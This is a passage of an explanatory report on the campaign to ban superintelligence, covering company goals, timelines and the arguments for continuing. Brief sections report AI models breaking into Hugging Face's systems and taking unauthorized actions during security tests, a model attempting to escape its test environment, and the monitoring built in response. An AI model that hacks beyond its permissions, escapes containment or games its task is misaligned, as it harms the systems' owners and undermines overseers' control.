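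OpenAI had some reason to ask the institute about Musk, who had donated $10 million to it in 2015 and signed its pause letter. But many of the subpoenas seem to have covered more than his involvement. Encode, a nonprofit, had supported California's AI transparency law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said OpenAI had demanded his communications about that law with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, according to The Decoder.

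Calvin has a point, since messages to legislators about a transparency law have little obvious bearing on who paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But his evidence concerns Encode. Kwon and O'Leary gave general explanations, with no reason specific to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did subpoena the institute and said it was looking for Musk's influence, but it sought more from at least one of the other groups than this reason easily explains.

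### The call for red lines

Some senior people at the same companies had signed a different appeal a month before the superintelligence statement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Three research and policy groups organized it, including the center at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded.

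The Global Call for AI Red Lines press release lists OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Google DeepMind principal scientist Ian Goodfellow and Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton among the signatories at the launch. By July 2026 the campaign's website also listed Pachocki. None of the five companies had signed as an organization, but Z.ai had. The prominent names on the site included no employee of Meta or xAI, although one signatory, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, was an outside adviser to xAI.

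OpenAI's chief scientist signed the campaign's call for red lines but not the superintelligence statement, likely in part because the campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its examples include letting AI control nuclear launches and using AI for mass surveillance, and someone could support a treaty against both while working on superintelligence. The organizers also proposed building on companies' existing voluntary commitments, so a signatory from one of those companies could see the call as asking governments to enforce promises the company had already made.

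The call they signed does, however, include a deadline and a demand for "robust enforcement mechanisms", which neither the extinction-risk statement nor the superintelligence statement mentions. By signing, they accepted in principle that governments should forbid some kinds of AI and enforce the prohibition across borders. Their disagreement with people who want to ban superintelligence is therefore about which kinds to forbid, at least if they would accept a treaty that inconvenienced their own employers.

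### The hunger strikes

The other appeal of September 2025 addressed the companies directly. On 1 September, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described their differing demands.

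Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, whatever its competitors did, and to use its resources to help halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind agree to halt development if the other major companies did the same.

Anthropic had not publicly responded when the Standard published its report on 14 September, two weeks into Reichstadter's strike. The report included no response from Google DeepMind and did not say whether the newspaper had asked for one. By then Trazzi had fainted and stopped fasting on the advice of two doctors, but Reichstadter and Sheremet were still fasting.

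A company has good reason not to negotiate with hunger strikers, even when it partly sympathizes with them, because a concession would encourage others to put their lives at risk. Anthropic's silence is therefore weak evidence of its view of a halt. But some of the requests would have been very easy to grant. On the first day, Reichstadter gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei to meet him and discuss the dangers, and he said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He complained that Anthropic was building a technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk".

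## Which companies say they are building superintelligence?

OpenAI and Meta say outright that they are building superintelligence. Elon Musk says superintelligence is coming soon, but xAI's official mission is to understand the universe. Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually talk about "AGI" and "powerful AI". The Future of Life Institute wrote in the preamble to its October 2025 statement that "many leading AI companies" had the stated goal of building superintelligence, but among these five companies, that is clearly true only of OpenAI and Meta.

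Avoiding the word "superintelligence" would not exempt a company from a ban, which would depend on what its systems can do. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that only matched the best human experts would not meet this definition, nor would one that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but was mediocre at much else. "All humans" is less clear, but it most naturally means each person individually, including the best in the world at a given task, rather than humanity working together.

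### OpenAI

OpenAI was already using the word "superintelligence" in May 2023 for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". But its mission statement mentioned only AGI, and the clearest early sign that it was aiming beyond AGI came in January 2025, in a post on Altman's personal blog titled *Reflections*. He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" and was starting to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He conceded that this sounded like science fiction.

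Altman did not explain what the true sense was. In a post that February, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". *Time* reported that in December 2024 he said he expected "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". So he thinks of superintelligence as something well beyond human level. "Many fields" is narrower than "essentially all cognitive tasks", but he also wrote in *Reflections* that "with superintelligence, we can do anything else". That would hardly be true of a system with large gaps in its abilities, so the ban would almost certainly cover what he describes.

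Altman made the plainest statement in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company," he wrote of OpenAI. He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence and had already reached the hardest scientific insights. Researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He did not know how far AI could go beyond human-level intelligence, but he expected to find out soon.

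In that essay, Altman also suggested that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what people collectively want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Like OpenAI's November 2025 post, this order would let a company build a superintelligence before it knew how to align it.

His timelines are less clear. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", which would mean the early 2030s if "a few" is three. In December 2025, seven weeks after the call for a prohibition, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a post marking the company's tenth anniversary, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." Two months later he told an AI summit in New Delhi that early versions might be only a couple of years away.

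These forecasts are compatible. Together they suggest that Altman thinks superintelligence could arrive around 2028 and would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2035. He did not make any of them conditional on scientific consensus or public consent. In July 2026, he said superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" and that he was "excited to get to work on that", according to Fortune (2026).

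OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," he said (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This was his personal view. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority, and Brockman left users to decide for themselves.

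Even if Brockman was right that OpenAI has reached AGI, the ban the signatories want would apply to superintelligence, not AGI. But Astra shows that their definition could be hard to apply. OpenAI had announced that summer that an internal version was behind advances on ten major open mathematical problems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. A model can therefore outperform the best people at some very hard tasks, and regulators would still have to decide whether it did so at "essentially all" tasks. If OpenAI has reached AGI, as Brockman believes, superintelligence is its main remaining goal.

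### Meta

On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. He told employees in an internal memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

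The name was probably in part a recruiting pitch. Zuckerberg was trying to lure researchers from his competitors, and his memo listed 11 who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman pointed out that superintelligence was still a vague, theoretical concept with no agreed formal definition. But Meta's spending suggests the name was more than a slogan. Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers and had just struck a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, a data-labeling company, partly to bring in Wang, who ran it.

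A month later Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that the improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected the rest of the decade to be decisive for the technology's path.

On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence for investors as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that he expected it soon, though probably in years rather than quarters.

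Zuckerberg's definition is very close to the signatories'. His "in every way" covers more than their "essentially all cognitive tasks", but he requires only that a system surpass human intelligence, while they require a significant margin. In practice, a developer with a system slightly better than people at everything would probably soon have a much better one, especially if the system could help build its successor. Meta is therefore openly pursuing what the statement would prohibit.

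Zuckerberg restated the goal a year later in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which the Wall Street Journal published on 28 July 2026. He wrote that the question of the age "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He treated it as settled that superintelligence will exist, which the signatories want to leave open, and moved on to how people should share it.

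He published a much longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. In it, he predicted that people would be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within the next few years.

### What "personal" means

"Personal superintelligence" could sound like something more modest than superintelligence, perhaps a very good assistant. Some of Zuckerberg's examples encourage this reading, since they don't require a machine more capable than every human. In the 2025 letter, he imagined AI that would help you "be a better friend to those you care about" and run on glasses that see and hear what you do. In the 2026 essay, he described an agent that plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

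But "personal" describes who gets the system and whose goals it serves, not how capable it is. Zuckerberg contrasts personal superintelligence with centralized superintelligence, controlled by a few companies, governments or experts. He wants Meta to offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power to those willing to pay. Each agent would follow its user's goals instead of Meta's. He argues that spreading superintelligence this widely is also the way to make it safe.

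Zuckerberg describes very capable AI. In the 2026 essay, he writes that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", that person could probably break into almost any technical system. He proposes giving everyone the same capability rather than weakening it. Elsewhere he promises a tutor with "a PhD in every subject".

He also expects Meta to pursue recursive self-improvement. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He concluded that Meta should allocate enough to stay competitive while leaving most of its capacity to users. He thought such a system might theoretically get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity supply, which suggests that Meta is planning for more than a better personal assistant.

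The ban would cover Meta's project even if Meta gave everyone an equal share of it, because the ban applies to development, not access.

Other companies say they are pursuing a particular kind of superintelligence. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was pursuing "humanist superintelligence", which it wants to stay within limits and serve people. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product.

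### xAI

Musk has predicted superintelligence more often than he has promised to build it. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to build a "good" AGI whose purpose was to understand the universe. The company's mission statement has kept the universe and does not name superintelligence. (The planned name SpaceXSI is no evidence of a new goal, since it followed President Trump's order on terminology.)

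At the 2023 launch, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. In March 2024, he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At a Y Combinator event for startup founders in June 2025, he defined digital superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything" and said it might arrive that year or, if not, "next year for sure". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, and AI smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031.

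In less than two years, Musk moved his date for the first milestone from 2025 to as late as 2027, but his date for the second by only a year or two. His near-term dates deserve some skepticism because he has already missed one, but the predictions show what he means by "superintelligence".

Musk's June 2025 definition of superintelligence is almost the same as the signatories', except that it doesn't require AI to outperform humans by a significant margin. AI smarter than all humans combined would meet the signatories' definition however it is read, even if "all humans" means everyone working together. Musk's late-2025 remark that AI, not humans, would eventually be in charge was about AI of this kind.

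Musk's forecast about the whole industry is weaker evidence of his company's goal than Altman's description of OpenAI, because someone can predict an outcome without wanting it. But Musk runs xAI, which trains some of the most capable models in the world, and in October 2025 he put the chance that its planned Grok 5 would reach AGI at 10% and rising. He appears to expect the industry to build superintelligence within a few years and wants xAI to be among the leaders when it does. If xAI trained a system of the kind he forecasts, the ban would cover it.

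### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis usually talks about AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. These include the creativity to invent new scientific theories, which many looser definitions leave out. In an April 2025 television interview, he said he expected AGI in five to ten years, and he has since moved that estimate earlier.

AGI as he defines it would fall outside the ban, because a system that could do everything people can do would match them, and the signatories want to prohibit one that significantly outperforms them. Google DeepMind could in principle reach its stated goal without violating the ban, but OpenAI and Meta would have to give up theirs.

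That distinction may not last long in practice. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, published a scale for measuring progress toward AGI. Its lower levels rate a system by the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms. The top level, labeled "artificial superintelligence", is for a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. On this scale superintelligence is the highest form of AGI, so a company that says only that it is working on AGI has not said at which level it will stop.

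The laboratory's researchers do not expect progress to stop at human level either. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, they thought it plausible that by 2030 someone would build AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They saw no fundamental barrier to going further, and treated more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for. These views fall short of a declared plan to build superintelligence, but they show that the laboratory recognizes its work could lead to it.

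In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and had picked up too much science-fiction baggage. He proposed "powerful AI" instead, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and mathematics. It could do anything a person working remotely could do and carry out projects lasting days or weeks by itself. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

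The description of "powerful AI" is no more modest than that of "superintelligence", though the phrase sounds milder. A single copy might fall outside the ban because "most relevant fields" is narrower than "essentially all cognitive tasks". (This argument would be weaker under the institute's launch announcement, which required only "most" cognitive tasks.) Speed also weakens the argument. A system that produces Nobel-level work in a few days when a laureate would need a year is significantly outperforming the laureate, even if the quality is the same. And if regulators counted millions of cooperating copies as one system, hardly any human expert could compete with it. The ban would probably cover powerful AI, though Anthropic would have a better argument than Meta that its system falls outside it.

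In January 2025, Amodei also told the Wall Street Journal that AI would before long be "better than almost all humans at almost everything", and "eventually better than all humans at everything". The first phrase falls just short of the signatories' definition of superintelligence because it includes "almost" twice. The second describes superintelligence without using the word.

Amodei wrote in the 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and in January 2026 Amodei thought they could be one to two years away. These are forecasts, like Musk's. Anthropic describes its mission as helping the world get through the arrival of transformative AI safely, not as building superintelligence, but its business is training models that get steadily closer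 to the powerful AI Amodei describes.

Observers have tended to ignore these differences in vocabulary. Axios called the policy essays that Hassabis, Amodei, Zuckerberg and others published in July 2026 "competing blueprints for superintelligence". Zuckerberg used the word constantly, but Hassabis and Amodei prefer other terms, so the label fits them only if one judges by the systems they expect. The table applies the October 2025 definition to each company's own description.

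| Company | Main term | Its leaders' definition | Stated timeline | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | Systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" | Early versions perhaps by about 2028; "almost certain" by 2035 | Yes |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way" | "In the next few years" (August 2026) | Yes |
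| xAI | AGI as a goal; digital superintelligence as a forecast | For superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | 2026 or 2027; smarter than all humanity by 2030 or 2031 | Yes for superintelligence; not for AGI at human level |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | Five to ten years (April 2025), since shortened | No, unless it went significantly beyond the best humans |
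| Anthropic | Powerful AI; "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, much faster, in millions of copies | One to two years at the earliest (January 2026) | Probably, because of its speed and scale |

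## What reasons do the companies give for continuing?

No company has answered the call for a ban point by point, but company leaders have often explained why they keep building more capable AI. They mostly did so in essays, interviews and policy documents about other subjects, so their reasons may not all apply to a ban. For example, a good argument against one company stopping alone may not be an argument against a law that stops every company.

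### A less careful rival would take over

Anthropic has made the fullest version of this argument. In February 2026 it gave up an earlier commitment to pause, and its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains why. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused to work on safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, because it would no longer have the most advanced models to study.

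Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that the company had felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks quoted by Firstpost. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

The argument depends on the company being and remaining more careful than its rivals, which almost any company can believe about itself. People who worried about a race have twice added a competitor to it. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google with the technology, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they distrusted OpenAI.

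Commercial pressure can also weaken a company's caution. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement of its views, Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not discussed incentives at all, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. A critic whose case appears in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, that it described as advancing that frontier. If the critic is right, Anthropic went from trying to catch up with its rivals' models to trying to surpass them.

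Events in the summer of 2026 also count against the broadest version of the argument. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Neither waited for its rivals to agree, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A leading company can therefore withstand a short, partial pause, but this is weak evidence about whether it could withstand stopping for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic had in mind.

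Anthropic's argument is about what one company can achieve alone, and the company doesn't conclude that nobody should stop. It wrote in the same framework that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their systems are safe.

### The argument in numbers

To see why that distinction matters, suppose two companies are deciding whether to stop or continue. The numbers below are illustrative and measure how much a company values each outcome, not how good the outcome is for anyone else.

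| What the company does | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 | 1 |
| Continues | 4 | 2 |
| Continues, with an expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Start without the penalty. If its rival stops, a company gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing, so it continues. If its rival continues, it gets 1 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so it continues again. The other company reasons the same way. Both continue and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by stopping together. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

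Now suppose that a law penalizes continuing. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Continuing is worth 1 more than stopping whatever the rival does, so any expected penalty above 1 makes stopping the better choice. Suppose the expected penalty is 1.5. If its rival stops, a company gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If its rival continues, it gets 0.5 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Both companies therefore stop and get 3 each, which is more than they would get without the law, so a company that continues only because it fears its rival should want the law to pass.

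The law has to be enforceable, though. A penalty worth 3 gives an expected penalty of 1.5 if regulators catch half of violators. If they catch only 30%, the expected penalty drops to 0.9 and both companies choose to continue again.

The law also has to cover every developer that matters. Suppose a third developer, beyond the law's reach, carries on and takes much of what the other two gave up. Stopping together is now worth only 1.5 to each of the two. If continuing together is still worth 2 before any penalty, both would prefer that. A heavy enough penalty could still force them to stop, but each would be worse off and have a reason to fight the law.

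The fear of a less careful rival is a good argument against a company stopping alone. It counts against a binding ban only if the ban leaves out some rivals or regulators cannot check what rivals are doing.

The example assumes that the companies lose money and position by racing, but that no one dies. Leaders who took extinction seriously might value a race at 1 instead of 2. They would then prefer to stop together even if the outsider kept racing, as long as their stopping made extinction less likely.

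### China would take the lead

American companies usually cite China as the rival that the law would not bind. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued that whichever countries lead in AI will shape the global balance of power, including how far democratic values spread. He said that developers copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put it at risk. He thought falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any particular danger from the technology.

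In 2023, Sam Altman proposed that developers of the most capable models should need a license. Two years later, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its review of the companies.

The lead over China is thin. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios, and anyone could download and modify it. Dario Amodei wants to widen the lead by making it harder for China to catch up. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reported that he argued privately at the G7 summit that June for restrictions that would exclude China from the chip trade. In July he also called for tighter limits on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

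Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the superintelligence statement, argues that being first to build something is an advantage only if you can control it. He wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere.

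Browne says that governments should "in principle" be able to agree on this. In practice, a government might believe that it could control a superintelligence, or suspect that the other side was secretly building one. Either belief would give it a reason to continue, as in the two-company example. Only governments that share Browne's view of the danger would see nothing to gain from winning the race. To include the others, an agreement would need inspections they trusted.

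Zuckerberg also weakened his own case in places. He wrote that American export controls on chips have succeeded in slowing foreign laboratories, in which case the United States has some control over how much time it has. He accepted that if American companies got more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer. And Meta itself has delayed a launch for much longer than a month. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, cited the decision to hold back its Muse model for months as an example of responsible leadership, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. (One company's delay does not slow a whole country, but it does suggest that a few months are not always fatal.)

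The China argument is therefore strongest against a years-long ban that binds only the United States. It is weaker against a ban that China has joined and that each side can verify, and some of the companies have offered to slow down on those conditions.

### The benefits are too large to delay

Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that to happen much sooner because of AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

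This is a serious moral argument. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented a third of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, and campaigners for a ban should be able to explain what would justify them.

The argument for delay is that it could lower the chance that everybody dies. About 8 billion people are alive today, so reducing the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point saves 20 million lives in expectation. On these numbers, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than that, even ignoring everyone not yet born. If the risk is around 10%, the delay would need to remove only a fortieth of it. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, though he may not have meant extinction every time.

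The calculation can also count against delay. On these assumptions, someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand should not accept even a year's delay. A ban that lasted ten years would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The superintelligence statement sets no end date, so its critics can fairly ask how much safety each additional year would add.

A ban would also leave many of AI's benefits intact. Zuckerberg and Chan's research organization, Biohub, has already released AI models of cells and proteins that scientists use to design drugs. These are specialized tools, not superintelligence. Medical progress also depends on more than intelligence. Zuckerberg wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators would have to change how they test and approve treatments to keep pace with AI. If they don't, patients might not get treatments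 a full year earlier even if superintelligence arrived a year earlier.

### Safety comes from building and testing

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a major reason the company exists is that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models. It published the piece two weeks before the date on the pause letter.

It gave several reasons for this. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written set of principles. Researchers also need to study how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only way to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

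Altman makes a related argument about releasing models. In 2023 he told an audience that people learn what is wrong with imperfect systems by using them. On this view, each model should be only a modest step beyond the last, so that mistakes stay small enough to fix.

There is good evidence that companies learn this way. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and it used its own models to develop the filters behind them. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. The companies probably could not have designed these controls so well without watching their models misbehave.

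But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, a problem Anthropic itself raised in 2023. It wrote that in the worst case, making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, and that this case "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". A long run of models that seemed safe would then be little evidence that the next one was safe. Anthropic also wrote that if safety turned out to be nearly that hard, the right course could include "halting AI progress in the meantime", and that everyone should act as though this might be the situation until there was enough evidence that it was not. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want a similar burden of proof.

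The steps may also be too quick to learn from. Anthropic (2026) said in February that quick tests could no longer show that a model posed little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, though they did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Gradual progress works only if researchers understand one model before the company builds the next, so if they don't, the approach itself gives a reason to slow down.

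Anthropic wanted access to "near-human-level systems", which a ban on superintelligence would still permit. Some dangers might appear only above that level, and the dispute is over whether anyone should build more capable systems to find out. Browne answers that humanity will not get a second chance if the experiment goes wrong.

### The danger is not real, or is far off

Leaders of the other companies accepted in 2023 that AI might cause extinction. The most prominent people at Meta denied this or thought it was far too early to worry about it.

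Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear "preposterously ridiculous" in a BBC interview, according to People Matters, and "complete B.S." in 2024. He wanted to see at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before anyone worried about superintelligence. LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text. If so, he argues, superintelligence will need a design that nobody has thought of yet, and it is pointless to write safety rules for a machine without knowing how it will work.

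Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio in July 2023 that many of the warnings about AI were about models that did not exist. He called Meta's own models "quite stupid" (The Irish Times, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, 2023). Meta had released Llama 2 the day before. That November he compared the alarm to earlier moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle (Fortune, 2023). He recalled predictions that self-driving vehicles would have put every truck driver out of work by then, when the United States in fact had a shortage of drivers.

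Clegg left Meta at the start of 2025 and told the New Statesman (2025) that he did so because he feared he was becoming an insider. LeCun left at the end of that year, after twelve years at the company (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). He founded AMI Labs to develop what he calls world models, which are meant to understand physics and plan ahead.

Both have kept their opinions, which suggests that they were not merely repeating their employer's line. In October 2026 Clegg called tech leaders' warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*, 2026). The same month LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried about extinction "at all" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He blamed that summer's break-ins on the companies, whose test environments he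 called "leaky and horribly designed", and said that the models had done exactly what people asked of them.

LeCun is partly right about the break-ins. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's models had been trying to get a high score on their task and weren't pursuing a longer-term scheme. But the models had also acted against instructions. And if the leading AI companies' engineering is too poor to contain today's models, as he believes, it is hard to see why those companies should be trusted with much more capable ones.

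His technical argument has held up less well. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*). That exception is very large, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A system that excelled at little else might still be able to design its successor, including one with the understanding of the physical world that LeCun finds missing. He also argued that no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in different fields. The main reason to doubt this is recursive self-improvement.

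Clegg's remark about models that did not exist was accurate in 2023, but it is an odd objection to a ban on superintelligence, which is useful only before someone builds it. And if LeCun is right that nobody knows how to build one, a ban would have little effect on the companies for now. Someone who agrees with him can reasonably call the law a waste of effort, but can't also complain that it would delay enormous benefits or give China a decisive lead.

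Meta can no longer use this argument. In 2023 its chief AI scientist was ridiculing people who doubted that humans could control a superintelligence, and in 2024 Zuckerberg still described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". But by August 2026 Zuckerberg was predicting superintelligence within a few years and discussing how humanity could keep control of it. That November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Wang then wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

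### Zuckerberg's case for giving it to everyone

Zuckerberg now argues that the greatest danger is superintelligence in too few hands. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that no single system could serve all of people's conflicting values at once, so "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", however long engineers work on one. He prefers a balance of power in which billions of people's AI agents check one another, as people and institutions already do in a democracy.

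He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because rich people would no longer have better lawyers. By the same reasoning, he thinks the most dangerous thing a company could do is train a very powerful model and keep it for itself, even in the name of safety.

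Zuckerberg has identified a real problem, since a company or government with the only superintelligence might be impossible to vote out, sue or resist. The plans of more cautious companies do tend to leave the strongest models with a few people. He also asked why anyone who believed AI would make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it, which is a fair question for his competitors.

Power balances better in some areas than in others. One good lawyer can answer another in court, but a person who releases a new pathogen may need only days, while a vaccine takes months. Zuckerberg wrote that there were few precedents to show how large this risk was, and that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Waiting for harmful examples is risky in biology because the first one could be a pandemic.

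Companies may not be able to adjust either. As Axios pointed out, once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor how people use it or take it back. Zuckerberg acknowledged this difficulty in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) interpreted this change as a possible retreat from open models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, on the day Zuckerberg published the 2026 essay.

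His answer to recursive self-improvement is even weaker. He conceded that a system could become more powerful than everyone else combined if it made the hundredfold gain in efficiency he thought possible. His remedy is to keep most computing power for users. But with that gain, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would match everything that people were running on the other 99%, and a system running on 10% would have about eleven times as much effective computing power as everyone else. His remedy could work only if the improvements spread to everyone's agents almost at once, or if several such systems emerged together and kept one another in check. He discussed the second possibility but admitted there was no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent.

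Zuckerberg also assumed that agents would be safe by the time billions of people relied on them, because nobody would adopt an agent they didn't trust. But people have trusted many products that turned out to be harmful, and an agent capable of deceiving its user would easily seem trustworthy. Distributing a billion superintelligences also doesn't obviously help if companies don't know how to control one.

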